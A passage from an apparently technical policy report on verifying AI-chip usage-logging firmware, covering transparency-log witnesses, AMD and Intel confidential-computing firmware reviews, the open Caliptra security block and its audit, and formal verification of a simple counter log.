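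transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians held 15 of the devices. The post acknowledges that all of them depend on the reputation of a single team and that the network needs more independent operators. It is unclear how many are still in use. In April 2026, Google listed only development and staging witnesses that ran on its cloud, and said it was still preparing its production witness.

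Even so, Armored Witness is a working example of the build link combined with much of the boot link. Its software scheme could work on the small logging processor proposed earlier if the vendor designed the boot ROM to require the proofs. The host's server could store the proofs, because altering one would only make it fail verification.

### The one-counter log in two capitals

The US and Chinese governments have now each read the six-line program, compiled it and obtained the same hash. If an accelerator attests the same hash, the inspector knows that the chip reports running the code both governments read. A later section covers whether that report is accurate. The April report from Reproducible Builds describes a proposal for a similar comparison on servers in the Tor anonymity network, using a standard security chip.

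Now suppose the vendor prepares a special version for chips in one country, with `delta = (now - last) / 2`.

| What the vendor does with the special version | What exposes it |
| --- | --- |
| Signs it but keeps it out of the log | A chip that enforces the log will not start it |
| Logs it with a recipe that names the clean source | Anyone who rebuilds it gets a different hash |
| Logs it with its real source | Reviewers can read the halving |
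| Logs it in a separate log that only one country sees | Honest witnesses will not sign both logs |

In the second case, the vendor has also signed a false statement that anyone can keep as evidence. All four cases depend on someone checking, so each government should run its own copy of a program like `verify_build`.

If there were only one approved version, the inspector could reject every other hash and would gain little from a log. The log becomes useful as updates accumulate, and it is more useful to the host, which can check that it received the same firmware as everyone else. A special version with a hidden shutdown function would be as visible in the log as one that miscounts.

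The witnesses would have to come from both sides. Suppose there are N of them and a chip accepts a checkpoint that M have signed. An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting logs, so for both logs to collect M signatures, at least this many witnesses must sign both:

`dishonest witnesses needed = 2M − N`

With 15 witnesses, a split view requires seven dishonest ones if the threshold is 11, but only one if it is eight. At 11, however, any five witnesses can block every update, including an urgent security repair, by refusing to sign. If each capital appointed seven witnesses and a neutral country appointed the last, either capital could block updates alone. The negotiators would have to settle who can block updates together with who may authorise them.

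## AMD and Intel firmware opened to outside reviewers

Two governments can compile the same firmware only if the vendor gives them the source code. Chip vendors seldom do, but AMD and Intel, which make the main processors in most servers, have published the source code for part of their security firmware. They also let engineers from Google, a large customer, search it for flaws. The code protects cloud customers' data and does not log usage, but like logging firmware, it has to support signed reports that people can believe without trusting whoever runs the machine.

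### Why Google needed to trust firmware it did not write

Cloud companies run many customers' virtual machines on one server. A program called a hypervisor manages them and can normally read all their memory, so customers have to trust the company and everyone who administers its servers. Confidential computing is meant to make that trust unnecessary. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain. It also provides an attestation of the code it has loaded, which the customer can check before sending any secrets. AMD's version is called Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), and Intel's is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

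Google sells confidential virtual machines on the promise that Google itself cannot read them. AMD and Intel wrote the firmware that enforces this, so customers depend on that firmware instead of on Google. Two Google engineers, Lagar-Cavilla and Cohen, acknowledged in *Security through collaboration* that closed firmware and proprietary hardware make such systems difficult to review.

Google acts as the host here and its customer as the inspector. Unlike many hosts under an AI agreement, Google wants the customer to be able to check, because the service is worth little otherwise.

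### Google's review of the AMD secure processor

SEV firmware runs on the AMD Secure Processor, a small Arm core separate from the server's main cores. Its boot ROM checks and starts a bootloader, which runs the SEV firmware as a separate application. The Secure Processor resembles the small logging processor proposed earlier, except that it does many other jobs and can access the server's main memory.

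Google's cloud security engineers worked with AMD's firmware team and Project Zero, a Google group that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) describes their several months of work on the third generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. AMD supplied the source code and production chips. Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Google Partner in Unprecedented, EPYC Cybersecurity Effort* called the access "seemingly unprecedented".

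The reviewers read the code and ran standard tests for cryptographic mistakes. They also wrote fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of strange inputs, and plugged in a device that imitated malicious hardware. They found 19 issues, and AMD fixed all of them, according to Forshaw (2022). The worst let the reviewers defeat the protection and read a virtual machine's private memory.

One flaw arose because the firmware did not clear a work area between commands, so one customer's data could influence a later result. Another appeared only when the reviewers combined components that each behaved reasonably alone. A reviewer who checked each function of a logging program separately could miss this kind of flaw.

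Cohen and colleagues concluded that the firmware meets "a high security bar". Their review excluded physical attacks, which SEV is not designed to withstand. Academic researchers later reported flaws that might let someone with physical access run their own code on the secure processor. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company considered the attack outside SEV's threat model but released mitigations in December 2025. A cloud company can partly justify excluding physical attacks because it guards its own buildings, but an inspector can't, because the host has the chips.

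### AMD's source release

On 30 August 2023, fifteen months after Google's report, AMD (2023) announced that it had published the SEV source code so that customers could "thoroughly review the technology". In the same announcement, Microsoft's Mark Russinovich described the release more cautiously, praising AMD for publishing "portions" of its security firmware.

The release covers fourth-generation EPYC processors, but Google had reviewed the third generation, so outsiders did not get the exact code that Google examined. The licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) Firmware License*, lets anyone copy and modify the code free of charge to evaluate it for use with AMD hardware. Readers may not use the code to develop patents, and AMD accepts no contributions. The licence does not require readers to keep their findings secret, so a government could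 read the code and publish a critical report.

Outsiders apparently cannot rebuild the shipped binary, so they have to trust AMD's statement that the source is version 1.55.25 of the firmware. On the day of the release, hlandau (2023), a commenter on the Linux news site Phoronix, complained that there was no build system. Another commenter, on Phoronix's *AMD Publishes SEV Firmware As Open-Source*, said that header files and build scripts were missing and that AMD would have to sign any new version before a chip would run it. Forum comments are weak evidence, but anyone who downloads the code can check these claims.

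AMD also withheld other code that runs on the same secure processor. The *AMD Platform Security Processor (PSP) Firmware Integration Guide*, from the open-source firmware project coreboot, lists several such binaries, including programs that set up memory before the main cores start. AMD has since published start-up code for its later Turin servers, as the firmware company 3mdeb reported in *New adventure* (2026).

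AMD's *SEV-SNP Firmware Vulnerabilities* describes two flaws that an external researcher reported after Google's review, one of medium severity and one of low severity. The medium-severity flaw could expose old data from other customers because the firmware failed to initialise some memory, an error much like the uncleared work area. It is unclear whether the published source code helped the researcher.

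### Intel's source release

Intel's equivalent code is the TDX module, which manages the protected virtual machines and prevents the hypervisor from interfering with them. Intel published the module's source in August 2022 and further versions in February and November 2023, each with instructions for a reproducible build. Intel describes the release as open source and says it wants users to be able to reproduce the official binary. It also publishes the signed binaries, so an inspector can compile the source and compare the results using the method in the previous section. Intel has done the same for the loader that installs the module. This is much better evidence for the build link than AMD offers.

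Intel has not published the hardware design or the microcode, the code inside a processor that controls how it carries out complex instructions. The unpublished microcode includes MCHECK, a program that verifies that the server's memory is set up safely before TDX starts. Intel delivers MCHECK encrypted, and Google's reviewers warned that a flaw in it could compromise the whole start-up sequence and the protected virtual machines. A government could read all the published TDX code and reproduce the binary exactly, but it would still depend on MCHECK without having seen its code.

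### Three reviews of TDX

*Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes a nine-month review in 2022 by engineers from Google Cloud and Project Zero. Intel gave them design documents and the source code of the TDX module and its loaders before the first processors with TDX shipped. It gave them no test machines, microcode or hardware designs, so they had to judge the microcode and hardware from documentation.

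They examined 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed 10 security issues. Intel rated the worst at 9.3 on the standard ten-point severity scale because it would have let outside code run in a highly privileged processor mode. Before the production release, Intel fixed nine of the issues in the code and dealt with the tenth by changing its instructions to the companies that write servers' start-up firmware.

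Only two of the ten issues were memory errors, which a safer programming language largely prevents. Most were logic errors, which Aktas and colleagues attributed to the complexity of Intel's processors and of TDX. A bug that halved a chip's usage count would also be a logic error.

Microsoft and Intel then reviewed TDX 1.5, a version that can move a running virtual machine to another server. Their report, which Intel published, describes six vulnerabilities.

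Google reviewed version 1.5 again in 2025. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) describe the review in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*. They worked from source code that was already public, but this time they had a machine that could run TDX. They found five more vulnerabilities in the production release. The worst, rated 7.9, let a malicious host switch a virtual machine into a debugging mode during migration, after the module had already checked that debugging was off. The host could then read everything in the virtual machine. The other four, rated between 4.1 and 4.4, could leak the module's own memory. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) reports that the review lasted five months and produced another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements.

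| Google's review | What the reviewers had | Confirmed findings | What they did not examine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD SEV, published 2022 | Source code and production chips | 19 issues | Physical attacks |
| Intel TDX 1.0, published 2023 | Pre-release source code and documents | 10 issues | Microcode, hardware design |
| Intel TDX 1.5, published 2026 | Public source code and a working machine | 5 vulnerabilities, 35 lesser items | MCHECK, some leaks through memory access patterns |

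The reviews covered different code and counted findings differently, so the falling totals don't show that fewer flaws remain in the firmware. Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines to the module, roughly a hundred times the length of a logging program of a few hundred lines. The worst flaw was in the feature that moves virtual machines, which Google had never enabled for its customers. Swidowski and colleagues warn that flaws in a feature can remain exploitable even when customers don't use it. They want Intel to let hosts turn off whole features at start-up and to show this in the attestation.

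The team also tried Google's Gemini language models as reviewers. In about five hours, Gemini checked 97 functions for one type of flaw, in which a processor leaks data while executing instructions it may later discard. It produced about 200 reports, almost half of them duplicates. After three days of sorting, the team had 16 plausible cases. Intel had already fixed nine of these, five were new, and two could not be exploited on current hardware. A small inspectorate could therefore use language models to check far more code than its staff could read, though it would still need specialists to reject the false alarms.

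### The limits of a review by a powerful customer

These reviews are good evidence that outsiders with access can find serious defects the vendor missed. They also led to repairs. This helps an inspector who fears a dishonest host, because each repair removes a way for the host to make a chip misbehave while its attestation looks normal.

The reviews offer less protection against a dishonest vendor. AMD designed SEV on the assumption that its own hardware and signed firmware are trustworthy, and Intel made a similar assumption about itself for TDX, so the reviewers looked for ways a hostile operator, device or virtual machine could break in. They might have noticed a hidden shutdown function while reading the source, but they were not systematically looking for one, and it could have been in the code they never received. Nvidia's GPU firmware is closed, and allowing the same kind of review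 would answer only part of the Chinese regulator's question about the H20.

Google also had unusual leverage, as a large buyer of processors that wanted assurance before it offered the new features to its own customers. A foreign government that buys few chips cannot expect a vendor to hand over source code on request. It would need a treaty obligation, or large buyers that refused to install chips with unreviewed logging firmware. (The section on Caliptra describes an audit programme run by the Open Compute Project, an industry body, that doesn't depend on one customer's influence.)

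Google sells services built on SEV and TDX, so it has a commercial interest in a favourable verdict. Its detailed descriptions of flaws are stronger evidence than its general conclusion that the firmware is good, because other specialists can check the flaws.

The timing of disclosure would also be a problem for an inspector. Intel sent customers the repaired TDX modules between September and December 2025, but the public did not learn of the flaws until 10 February 2026. The delay gave cloud companies the months they needed to test and install such a sensitive update, and gave their customers time to change the versions they would accept. An inspector who was not told early would have kept accepting attestations from vulnerable firmware. An AI agreement should therefore entitle inspectors to early warning, even though a dishonest inspector could use that time to exploit the flaw.

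Attestation can also lag behind repairs. Swidowski and colleagues found that if an operator updates the microcode on a running server, the attestation doesn't reflect the change until a separate signing component restarts. The customer receives no notice of when to request a new report.

### Trade secrets, licensed code and encrypted images

A vendor can reasonably object that opening all of an accelerator's firmware would expose trade secrets, because the code that manages power and memory may reveal how the company gets more speed from its circuits. A logging program that only reads a counter, subtracts and signs reveals very little. If that program runs on its own small processor, the vendor can publish all of that processor's code and keep the rest closed. The vendor would still have to document exactly which operations each counter includes, but that is a much smaller disclosure than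 opening all the firmware.

A vendor may also have no right to publish code that it licensed from others, and outsiders may need licensed tools to rebuild the firmware. AMD's *PSP FW Delivery Release Note* for some of its PC processors says that AMD compiled the secure processor's firmware using an Arm licence. That probably refers to a commercial compiler, which an outsider would have to buy to repeat the build. Replacing every licensed part of a large existing program could take years, but a vendor writing new logging firmware can avoid the problem by choosing a free compiler and using no licensed libraries. Even the much larger TDX module depends on essentially one outside library, Intel's own cryptography code.

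If a firmware image is encrypted, an inspector can still compare its hash between customers, but cannot check the file against a build from source or examine its instructions. The vendor's signature is enough to stop a host from altering firmware, so the vendor can sign the logging firmware without encrypting it and keep encrypting the rest.

Isolation works only if the closed code cannot affect the log. MCHECK is outside the TDX module, but the module relies on it to confirm that the server's memory is safely configured. On an accelerator, closed firmware might control which events a counter records, the clock setting, or which processors can write to the logging program's memory.

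The separate processor should therefore start before any closed firmware and lock the settings it depends on. AMD made a similar fix after Google's review, changing its firmware to confirm that the server's memory layout was locked before relying on it. An inspector would also have to examine the circuit to check that the closed processors cannot undo the lock.

Swidowski and colleagues go further and recommend that Intel let other parties write their own TDX modules, using whatever programming language, features and analysis tools they choose. Intel has already reserved a field in its attestation format for the module signer's key, in case others produce their own versions. An accelerator vendor could likewise let others write the firmware for its logging processor. The host's government and the inspector would write it together, and the vendor would supply only the processor, a documented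 connection to the counters, and a boot ROM that accepts firmware signed by both.

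## Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-centre chips

If a logging processor's circuit and boot ROM stayed secret, writing its firmware jointly would help much less. Caliptra is a design for a small security processor with both made public. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project at the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body that shares designs for data-centre equipment. Chip makers can copy the block into their own processors, accelerators and storage drives, where it serves as the root of trust. It gives the chip a cryptographic identity and signs a record of the firmware the chip loads, but it does not count the chip's computation.

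### From reset to a signed report

Caliptra has its own RISC-V core, which runs three programs in turn. The boot ROM starts the first mutable code, which is the earliest program that the vendor can change after manufacture. The first mutable code then starts the runtime firmware, which answers requests from the rest of the chip.

The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes two ways of connecting the block. In passive mode, the only one in the 1.x versions, the surrounding chip largely starts itself:

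1. When the power comes on, the chip's own boot ROM and Caliptra's boot ROM both start.
2. The chip's ROM fetches Caliptra's firmware and hands it over through a mailbox, a memory buffer with strict rules on who may write to it.
3. Caliptra's ROM checks the firmware's signatures, hashes it and starts it.
4. The chip's ROM hashes the next piece of the chip's firmware, deposits the hash with Caliptra, and starts that piece.
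5. Each piece then does the same for the one after it.
6. On request, Caliptra signs a report of the deposited hashes.

In passive mode, Caliptra records the hashes that the chip sends rather than hashing the chip's other firmware itself. The specification lists false measurements from the surrounding chip as an attack path and gives no mitigation. A vendor could hide altered logging firmware by having the firmware that runs before it send Caliptra the hash of the unaltered version.

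Version 2.0 added subsystem mode, in which a second small processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), runs the chip maker's own firmware. Caliptra checks a signed list of the chip's firmware, then authorises the MCU's firmware before the MCU can run it. The MCU fetches the remaining firmware and uses Caliptra to authorise each piece. This removes most of the reliance on hashes reported by other firmware. It also lets Caliptra keep a chip from starting, so a host that fears remote shutdown has to read Caliptra's code as closely as the logging firmware.

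The signing keys depend on the code that Caliptra has loaded. Each chip has a secret number in its fuses, tiny links that the factory sets once. Caliptra derives a starting value s0 from that number and then computes, in simplified form:

```
s1 = F(s0, hash of first mutable code, debug state)
s2 = F(s1, hash of runtime firmware)
```

F is a keyed hash function. Caliptra makes a signing key pair from each value, and each stage signs a certificate for the next stage that contains the measured hashes. Changing one line of the runtime firmware changes s2 and therefore the key. The altered firmware cannot compute the old key because the first mutable code doesn't pass on s1. The debug state is included because a chip with its debugging port open may reveal its registers to the operator.

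The chain of certificates begins with the vendor, so Caliptra does not by itself stop a vendor from certifying a key kept on an ordinary computer. The factory may also know the secret in the fuses. In version 2.1, the chip can generate this secret itself, outside equipment can supply it, or the two methods can be combined. The outside equipment could keep a copy.

Caliptra partly remedies this by letting the chip's owner have it add fresh randomness in two 16-byte slots after delivery. This gives the chip a new identity key that nobody can derive from the factory secret alone, and the owner then trusts only that key. Under an AI agreement the owner would be the host, so the inspector would have to be present when the host registers the key, to confirm that the key comes from the chip and not from someone holding the factory's copy of the secret.

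### Releases and adoption

CHIPS Alliance (2022), a Linux Foundation consortium for open hardware, announced on 13 December 2022 that Caliptra had joined it. OCP still publishes the major versions of the specification. The dates below come from a roadmap in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a conference presentation. The contents draw on both that presentation and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*.

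| Version | Date | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | February 2024 | Identity, measurement, attestation, owner's approval of firmware |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Faster signature checks, bug fixes |
| 1.2 | Not on the roadmap | Checks of other firmware against a signed list |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | Subsystem mode, recovery, signatures meant to resist quantum computers |
| 2.1 | September 2025 | Quantum-resistant key exchange, key management for encrypted drives |

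On 15 October 2025, CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the RTL for version 2.1, the latest version on the project's release list. According to CHIPS Alliance (2026), Microsoft and the chip maker NXP were due to present version 2.2, which can receive firmware over USB, at an OCP conference in October 2026.

Establishing which chips contain Caliptra is much harder. Axiado, which designs control chips for servers, says its design includes the block, but that doesn't show that a chip is on sale. It is unclear whether any processor or accelerator that the four founders now sell contains it. Nvidia's H100 reached customers in 2022, too early to include the finished version 1.0. According to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, manufacturers must complete a trademark audit before they can claim to use Caliptra, so an inspector could at least ask a vendor for the result.

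### What is public and what is not

CHIPS Alliance publishes Caliptra's code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The release is much wider than AMD's or Intel's because it includes the circuit's RTL and the boot ROM.

| Part | Public? | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification, RTL, ROM source, firmware source, tests | Yes | The Caliptra project |
| Fuses, memory cells, noise source | Not normally | The chip maker |
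| The surrounding chip and its boot ROM | Not normally | The chip maker |
| Physical layout and fabrication | No | The chip maker and the factory |
| Keys that sign firmware and certify chips | No, by design | The vendor; the owner holds a second firmware key |

CHIPS Alliance asks chip makers to adopt the published code without modification, but its specification excludes the physical design, analogue circuits, work at the factory and testing after manufacture. CHIPS Alliance's *Integration Spec* also lets chip makers substitute their own circuit for switching clocks on and off. They have to supply some parts themselves, including the noise source from which Caliptra draws random numbers. A vendor that rigged the noise source to produce predictable numbers could reconstruct a chip's secret, even if the public RTL had no flaws.

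Anyone can change and compile the firmware source, but the chip will not run the result without the manufacturer's signature. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Spec* describes how the boot ROM hashes the manufacturer's public keys and compares the hash with a value in the fuses.

The owner must also sign Caliptra's firmware, and a chip maker can provide fuses that fix which owner's key is accepted. Two governments could hold the owner's key jointly, so that each signature needed both of them. The vendor could not then replace Caliptra's firmware alone, which is much of what Petrie and Aarne wanted from their rule that several parties approve each update. However, either government could also block a security patch, the same drawback that arose with transparency-log witnesses.

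### Release hashes

An inspector needs to know which hashes a genuine Caliptra should report. In April 2026 a project developer added tables listing the hashes, exact source version and security version number of every official ROM and firmware release (swenson, 2026, *Add release history tables and ci-tools/release/release_info.py*). Each ROM has two builds, one with debugging messages and one without, so an inspector also needs to know which one the chip maker used.

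A tool regenerates the tables, normally by downloading the finished binaries and extracting or recalculating their hashes. This catches copying errors but doesn't show that a binary was built from the source. One ROM release, version 1.0.3, had no finished binary, but the tool can build it from source.

The change doesn't include a claim that anyone who compiles the source will get the same bits, so it would be premature to call Caliptra's builds reproducible. But the source is complete enough to compile, and the project has published the hash that a rebuild would have to match. Two governments could therefore check any release by compiling it themselves and comparing hashes, which they could not do with AMD's firmware.

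### NCC Group's audit

Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to examine Caliptra before version 1.0 came out. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes 30 person-days of work by two consultants between 16 August and 14 September 2023, a fraction of the time Britain's Huawei centre spent on each product. The consultants had full access to the source of the boot ROM, first mutable code and runtime firmware. The RTL was out of scope, but they consulted it when they needed to understand the hardware.

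| Severity | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Critical | 0 |
| High | 2 |
| Medium | 5 |
| Low | 6 |
| Informational | 13 |

NCC Group's *Public Report Caliptra Security Assessment* calls all 26 findings vulnerabilities, but half are informational, a category that the report says does not describe current vulnerabilities. Its summary says that the developers had correctly fixed every finding by 13 October 2023, but its table marks one informational finding "Risk Accepted", meaning that they chose not to fix it.

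One of the high-severity flaws was in the boot ROM. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with other parts of the chip, and a lock was supposed to stop them from interfering with each other. But Caliptra didn't check and take the lock in a single step, and it could read the circuit's result while the rest of the chip held the lock. A malicious chip could therefore make Caliptra verify the hash of a clean firmware image while loading a different one, which would let unsigned code run inside the component that reports on all the other firmware.

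The other high-severity flaw was in the service that derives keys for other parts of the chip. A request from one part could change the key Caliptra used for another part, so an attestation might carry a certificate for one key and a signature from a different one. Logging firmware would probably depend on this service.

The developers wrote the firmware in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, and the auditors found only one memory-corruption problem, which they rated low severity. But Rust lets programmers switch off its protections in blocks marked "unsafe". Caliptra had hundreds of these, too many to review in the time the auditors had, so they focused on those an attacker could most easily reach.

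They were less satisfied with the defences against voltage glitches. Caliptra relied on software that inserted random delays and repeated important checks. One start-up check was repeated after a fixed number of processor cycles, so an attacker who could disturb the first check could time a second glitch to disturb the repeat. The developers added another delay and comparison. But Kisliakov and colleagues warn that software only lowers the success rate of such attacks, and they recommend hardware sensors. A host that keeps thousands of chips for years can keep trying after many failures.

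The auditors also noted that, in the version they examined, Caliptra could not verify the part of the chip that loaded Caliptra's own firmware. They considered that closed part the real root of the measurements. The later subsystem mode addresses much of this criticism, although the MCU's boot ROM still starts alongside Caliptra's.

### The SAFE programme

NCC Group carried out the audit under rules that OCP was about to launch. Open Compute Project (2023) announced the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE) programme on 18 October 2023. Before then, cloud companies often commissioned separate audits of the same device, and Microsoft explained that the assurance from each audit usually stayed with the company that arranged it. Under SAFE, one outside review can serve many customers.

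The vendor and an approved reviewer begin with a threat model and agree on the scope of the review. The reviewer examines the device, the vendor fixes the problems found, and the reviewer tests the fixes. The reviewer then signs a short report that identifies the firmware by its hash and scores each finding. An inspector could require a published report for every hash that a chip attests.

OCP's community writes the criteria for reviewers, and Open Compute Project's *OCP-Security-SAFE* lists the firms that OCP has approved. The contacts named in Open Compute Project's *About OCP SAFE* all work for Google or Microsoft. One of them, Lagar-Cavilla, had written about Google's reviews of AMD's firmware. NCC Group helped to design the programme and is also an approved reviewer. None of this suggests that the Caliptra audit was lenient, since it criticised the design in detail, but a foreign government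 would probably want reviewers approved by its own experts.

NCC Group's *OCP SAFE How To* explains that a SAFE review has no pass or fail result, so the report is not a certificate. According to *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* by IOActive, another approved reviewer, only the vendor can submit the report to OCP, and it may delay publication or withhold the report. An AI agreement should take that choice away from the vendor, because inspectors learn little from reports that vendors have selected.

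The programme now has clearer standards. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* reports that OCP published security requirements for particular types of device in January 2026. Speakers from Microsoft and KonaSense have proposed a public transparency log that would build on SAFE reports and list each package within a firmware image separately. The logging program could have its own entry in such a log.

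### Later audits and formal checks

CHIPS Alliance said in 2025 that Caliptra's RTL, ROM and firmware had all been through SAFE audits, which would go further than NCC Group's work in 2023. This is the project's own claim, so an inspector should ask for the reports. The inspector should also check which releases they cover, because version 2.0 added a second processor.

Antmicro's *Caliptra Documentation* lists formal proofs for the circuit that performs elliptic-curve signatures, the type Caliptra has used since version 1.0. These proofs do not cover the boot process or the firmware, where the auditors found their most serious flaws. For most other hardware blocks, CHIPS Alliance's *Additional Resources* describes tests. Google, Microsoft and the non-profit lowRISC have expanded this testing for version 2.2, using large numbers of random but valid inputs and measuring how much of the design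 the inputs exercise. Like the performance tests that Tolk described, random tests are unlikely to find a hidden switch.

### Four American firms and one committee

Anyone can contribute to Caliptra after signing a licence agreement, and anyone can attend the weekly meetings. A technical committee of the four founding companies makes the decisions, settling major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. If each firm has one vote, three can adopt a change and any two can block it. The committee also controls the project's governance and decides who may use the Caliptra name.

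The published CHIPS Alliance charter lets individual volunteers join the committee if two-thirds of the voting members approve them based on the technical quality of their contributions, so a government could not get a seat this way.

All four founders have their headquarters in the United States, and the CHIPS Alliance's technical project belongs to a Delaware company, according to the Linux Foundation's *The CHIPS Alliance Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*. A Chinese inspector would therefore notice that one government could give orders to every voting firm. The three-quarters rule, which protects the founders from one another, wouldn't protect anyone from a demand that all four receive.

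The wider consortium is more international. ABI Research lists Futurewei, Huawei's American research company, as one of the consortium's core members, and an undated copy of the CHIPS Alliance website lists someone from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' software institute, apparently as a board member. Joining the consortium does not in itself give a member a vote on Caliptra.

An inspector could reasonably care more about the code than about the committee. If the committee adopted a suspicious change, anyone could see it, refuse to approve that version and continue from the previous one, as the licence allows. China could build its own chips from the design, though it would need the committee's permission to call them Caliptra. But the vendor controls what a chip runs through its signing key, so the inspector still needs attestation to catch a version that the committee never saw.

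### Where the logging firmware would sit

Putting the logging program inside Caliptra would be awkward, because the project wants chip makers to leave its code unchanged and every addition adds to the code that everyone must trust. The MCU is a better place for it. Its software kit includes an open boot ROM and Tock, a small operating system that uses the processor's memory protection to isolate programs from each other. The logging program could run under Tock, but the inspector would then have to trust Tock and any of the chip maker's code that runs with high privileges. The separate logging processor proposed earlier, with Caliptra checking its firmware, would be a cleaner design.

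In either arrangement, the program would keep the log as in the one-counter example, but Caliptra would sign the latest value h. Caliptra can hold a key for another part of the chip and tie that key to the measured firmware, so an altered logging program would get a different key.

The vendor still controls most of the path from the arithmetic to that signature.

| Component, in order | Status |
| --- | --- |
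| Signals that report each operation from the arithmetic units | Closed |
| The counter, and the circuits that reset, pause or clock it | Closed |
| The internal connection from the counter to the logging processor | Closed |
| Other firmware that can change the counter's settings | Mostly closed on Nvidia's GPUs |
| The logging processor's boot ROM and operating system | Open reference versions; the vendor's may differ |
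| The logging program | Could be fully open |
| The connection from that processor to Caliptra | Open on Caliptra's side only |
| Caliptra's logic and firmware | Open |
| The fuses, noise source and clock that Caliptra uses | Closed |

If the first component reports only every second multiplication, the log will show half the true count even if everything after that component works correctly. Adding Caliptra to the chip would not expose this, so the inspector would still need the test jobs described earlier, which are weak against hidden triggers.

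The vendor could close much of this gap by publishing the RTL of the counter, its controls and its connection to the logging processor. These circuits are small and reveal little about what makes the arithmetic units fast. The inspector would still need evidence that signals from every arithmetic unit reach the counter, and that the manufactured chip matches the RTL.

### Does an open design help attackers?

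Publication does help attackers. The NCC Group audit prints the compiled instructions of the weak start-up check and explains how someone with glitching equipment could exploit the timing. Any flaw discovered later in the boot ROM will remain in every chip already sold, and if Caliptra is widely adopted, chips from several vendors will share it.

On the other hand, the developers repaired that check four months before the roadmap's date for version 1.0, early enough that no production chip needed to contain the mistake. Code can be reviewed early without being published, as Google's confidential review of Intel's code showed. But publication lets people the vendor would not have invited keep looking for mistakes.

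CHIPS Alliance's threat model for Caliptra covers expert attackers with a developer's knowledge of the design. This follows a long-standing assumption in cryptography that an attacker knows everything about a system except its keys. The model excludes attacks that remove the chip's packaging, though a host with a good laboratory might well attempt them, and it leaves physical defences largely to the chip maker.

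A cloud company trusts its chip vendor and wants to hinder outsiders, so it may gain something from a closed design. In an agreement between rival states, the vendor and its government are among the suspects, and they already know the design. Keeping it secret would mainly hinder the foreign inspector who is trying to catch them. The case for publishing the RTL, boot ROM and firmware is therefore considerably stronger here than in ordinary commercial use.

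Caliptra protects the secrets in its fuses with a key built into the circuit. The specification calls this a "class" key, so many chips apparently share it. An inspector who took a sampled chip apart to compare it with the design might recover the key, and could then decode any fuse contents they managed to read from other chips of that class. The host would have good reason to insist on a different key for each batch, or on joint supervision of the laboratory.

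## Formally verified firmware: seL4, Knox and Parfait

NCC Group's two consultants could not examine all of the unsafe blocks in Caliptra's firmware in the 30 person-days they had. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that code meets its written specification, can cover every input and every state of a program. Researchers have formally verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and have verified a few simple security devices down to the circuit. A logging program of a few hundred lines is shorter than the code in any of these systems.

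### A specification for the one-counter log

A specification describes what a program must do and leaves out how. The one-counter log needs only a few lines:

```
state: i, total, h          (at installation: 0, 0, h_0)

step(now, time):
    delta  = (now - total) mod 2^64
    total' = total + delta
    entry  = (i, time, delta)
    h'     = H(h || entry)
    i'     = i + 1
    output (entry, h', sign(key, h'))
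```

A prime marks a value after the step. The total is a whole number with no upper limit, and both it and the counter start at zero.

The implementation is the six-line program, which keeps no total and stores only the last reading, in 64 bits. To prove that it refines the specification, one first writes down how the two states correspond:

`last = total mod 2^64, with i and h the same on both sides`

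The proof must then show that each step preserves the correspondence. Suppose it holds and both sides receive the same reading and time. A 64-bit subtraction discards multiples of 2^64, so `now - last` equals the specification's `delta`, and the outputs match. The program then stores `now`, which is the remainder when the new total is divided by 2^64, so the correspondence still holds. Since it also holds at installation, the outputs match for as long as the chip runs.

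If someone halves `delta`, no proof exists, because the outputs soon differ. There is also no proof if the halving starts on a set date or after the millionth entry, because the proof has to hold for every `time` and every `i`. Tolk said performance tests would not detect this kind of hidden switch.

The program that reads the counter again after signing is harder to catch, because the result depends on the mathematical model of the hardware. If the model lets the counter rise between two reads, `last` no longer matches the total and the proof fails. If the model freezes the counter during a step, the faulty program passes.

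A shutdown function also fails verification, provided the model treats a write to the chip's power or clock controls as an output. Proofs that rule out only run-time errors, like many in SPARK, would not detect any of these changes.

### Why rivals can share a proof

A formal proof is a series of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding the steps can take years, but checking them is mechanical. People write such proofs in a program called a proof assistant, and only a small part of it, the proof checker, has to be correct. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) points out that the proof assistant it uses, Isabelle, can also export a proof for a separate, simple checker to verify.

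Washington and Beijing could use a proof as follows:

1. They agree on the specification and the hardware model, and their experts read both line by line.
2. The vendor supplies the firmware and the proof.
3. Each government runs a checker of its choice on its own computer.
4. Each compares the hash of the verified binary with the hash the chip attests.

Governments don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because the checker rejects a false step from anyone. But a government that relies on another country's source review has to trust that the reviewers read carefully and reported honestly, or else spend months repeating the review.

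A proof about the binary also removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. If a compiler inserted a Thompson-style backdoor, the binary wouldn't meet the specification and the proof would fail.

### What seL4 proved

seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system reduced to a few functions. It divides memory and processor time among programs and controls which of them can communicate. If a logging program had to share a processor with the vendor's other firmware, a kernel like seL4 could keep that firmware away from the log.

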